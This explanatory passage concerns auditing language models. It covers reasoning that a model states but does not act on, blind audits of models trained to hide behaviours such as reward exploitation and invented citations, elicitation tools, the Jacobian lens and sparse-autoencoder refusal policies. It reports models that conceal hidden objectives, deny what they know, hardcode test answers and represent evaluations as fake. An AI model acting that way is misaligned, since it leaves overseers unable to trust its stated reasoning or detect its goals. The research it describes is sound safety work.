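The hint studies concern reasons that a model uses and doesn't cite. The opposite also happens. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, play a simple game in which each button pays out a random reward with its own average. The player has 50 presses and has to balance trying new buttons against pressing the best one so far. A well-known rule for this, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In a standard version, the score is

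$$U(a) = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average reward so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. Suppose that after 20 presses, one button has averaged 0.6 over 16 presses and another 0.3 over 4. Their scores are 1.21 and 1.52, so the rule picks the second, because the player knows less about it. A button nobody has pressed has an infinite score and always goes first.

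Schmied and colleagues asked the model to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87 percent of its chains of thought. Even then, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64 percent). An auditor who asked the model for the rule, or even watched it do the arithmetic, would have passed it on presence and correctness, although the model would have failed on use.

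Gemma 2 is much weaker than today's models, and further training with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap in smaller versions of it. But *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a newer model, gpt-oss-20b. The agent moves around a small grid, given as text, to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose that direction anyway. The researchers asked for the reports in separate runs and present the cases only as illustrations, so the cases show that this can happen but not how often.

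They tested more systematically when the model decides by cutting off its chain of thought at many points and making it choose a move immediately. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing 49 percent of the way through the text. In 753 decisions, the model eventually stated its choice in the text, and in all but one of them its preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. Much of the text that a reader would take for deliberation therefore came after the model had decided.

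The text still affects the action, since every token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Okcu and colleagues took the first part of the reasoning from one situation and attached it to another. On average, the model then gave a probability of 60 to 67 percent to the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning, and 13 to 17 percent to the move it had originally made in the new situation. Adding a one-sentence claim that the model's second choice was correct switched its preference every time when it had been less than 70 percent sure. When it had been at least 95 percent sure, the claim switched its preference in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence switched it in 9.6 percent.

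So the chain of thought affects which move the model chooses, but the model rarely changed its mind because it had corrected a fact. The researchers repeatedly asked it six questions about its current situation, such as whether it held the key. Across 682 changes in its preferred move, an answer went from wrong to right or right to wrong only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed right.

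### Blind audits

A stricter test of auditing is to deliberately train something into a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was scored in training, and to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The techniques in that study included having the model write the user's next message and having it continue raw text outside the format of a conversation. These could reveal a secret if the model has learned to keep it only when replying as the assistant.

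Human audits are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't try again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained copies of another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one hidden behaviour each, from a set of 14 that included favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations. Half of the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest. The auditor could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

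| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words the auditor supplies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

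The techniques worked only when a helper model tried them many times. Without the helper, the auditor never used the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty tool did harm because it often led models to report faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these.

The model's training mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, compared with 22.2 percent on those that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In the second group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat. Nobody knows which group a model with a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

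These rates probably overstate the auditor's ability, because nine of its ten guesses could be wrong and it knew there was something to find. They probably also understate what auditing can achieve, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a better auditor would presumably get more out of the same tools.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, hid facts instead of behaviours. One of their models, for example, uses the fact that the user is female when it gives advice, but answers that it has no information about her gender if she asks. The most effective techniques again needed no access to the network's internals. For instance, an auditor can write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. Reading the activations also helped consistently, but less.

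### Words the model has not written

Reading activations is attractive because it doesn't rely on what the model writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the *Jacobian lens*, a method for turning activations into words. A probe needs an expert to name the concept first, whereas the lens scores every token in the model's vocabulary and shows which ones the current activations make the model more likely to write, now or later.

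To build the lens, the researchers measure how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the final layer, and average this over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list in the last layer at the same token or a later one. $W_U$ holds the weights the model uses to turn final activations into token scores, "norm" rescales the activations, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to any one text and leaves the model's general tendency to produce a word.

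When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the instructions or the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it otherwise had not. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence that the model uses the representations than the words alone. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

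An auditor can use this lens to find things she didn't think to look for. But it gives her words rather than rules, so if she sees "trick" in the activations, she can't tell from that who is tricking whom, or under what conditions. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and in roughly the first third of the network its output is mostly noise. When they suppressed the representations the lens picks out, the model struggled with more complex reasoning but could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, so much of its processing takes place outside those representations. If a driving agent relied on roadside grass in the automatic way ALVINN did, "grass" might never appear in the lens's output.

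### Sparse autoencoders and readable policies

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features whether or not the model has a word for them. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $z$ as a long list of feature values $f$, most of them zero, and then to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_1 z + b_1), \qquad \hat z = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat z$ close to $z$ while allowing only a few features to be active at once. There are usually more features than activations, so features that share units in the original network can be represented separately. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

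In AuditBench, the autoencoder helped in a few cases. For one model with a hidden tendency to criticise proposals to regulate AI, the auditor's success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 when the autoencoder showed features about AI governance. Supplying the first words of replies, with a helper model, gave 15 in 16. Another model wrote the expected test answers directly into its programs. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding puzzles and missed the behaviour.

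Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, go a step further and fit a readable policy to the features. Their subject is when a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, refuses a request. From an autoencoder with 12,288 features, they kept the 75 that differed most clearly between harmful and harmless requests, and had another language model label them. The policy is a weighted sum:

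$$\text{refuse if}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{75} w_j f_j \ \ge\ \tau$$

They chose the weights $w_j$ to predict the probability that the model would begin its reply with "I can't", and the threshold $\tau$ to match its actual refusals.

| Requests | Policy's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% |
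| Harmful only, half of them refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |

This is a poor surrogate, and Habibi and colleagues say that it shows some of the model's tendencies rather than its full decision rule. Some of those tendencies would interest an auditor. For example, a feature for requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups has a weight of −3.14, so it counts towards complying. Consistent with this, the model refused only 32.0 percent of the 50 requests that activated the feature most, compared with 42.9 percent of requests overall. Most experts would expect it to be more careful with such requests.

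Other weights are misleading. The largest, +5.12, belongs to a feature that responds weakly to ordinary requests for information. Read as a rule, this weight means that the model tends to refuse ordinary questions, but the model refused requests with this feature slightly less often. Habibi and colleagues think that the fitting procedure used the weight to offset large negative weights elsewhere. Another feature responds both to conspiracy stories, such as a faked moon landing, and to requests to pick out the subject lines of corporate emails, so a single weight covers both. The labels are also approximate. Two researchers checked 25 of them and rated them 0.76 out of 1 on average.

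### Having the model write a program

All these methods try to recover a rule from a model that is making the decisions. Alternatively, the language model can write the rules as a program, which then makes the decisions. Young describes an earlier method by Lyu and colleagues that does this for single questions. The model translates the question into code, and running the code produces the answer. The stated reasoning is then the procedure that determined the answer, though the model may have mistranslated the question. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can put into symbols.

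The same division would have prevented Gemma 2's fault in Schmied and colleagues' game. The model could write out the rule for choosing a button, and a program that carried out that rule would have pressed the button with the highest score every time.

Suppose a language model writes a controller for a car, and the program contains these lines:

```
# Stop before the line at a red light
if light == "red" and distance_to_line < braking_distance(speed):
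    return "brake"
```

An engineer can audit this program as she would a rule base and might notice its mistake. If the car needs 40 metres to stop, the program starts braking only when less than 40 metres remain, which is too late to stop before the line. She can add a safety margin without affecting any other rule. The comment in the first line is like a rule the agent recites. It describes what the code should do, but the computer ignores it.

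The program has the usual limits of a rule base. It may lack a rule for a broken traffic light, and whatever sets the value of `light` needs its own tests. A language model can also quickly write more code than anyone will read.

The model that wrote the program remains as hard to audit as before. It may have left out a rule, or included a bad one, for reasons that don't appear in the code or comments. This matters less while the program stays fixed, because the engineer can check the code that will run. If the model revises the program after an incident, or takes over in situations the program doesn't handle, her audit no longer covers everything that drives the car.
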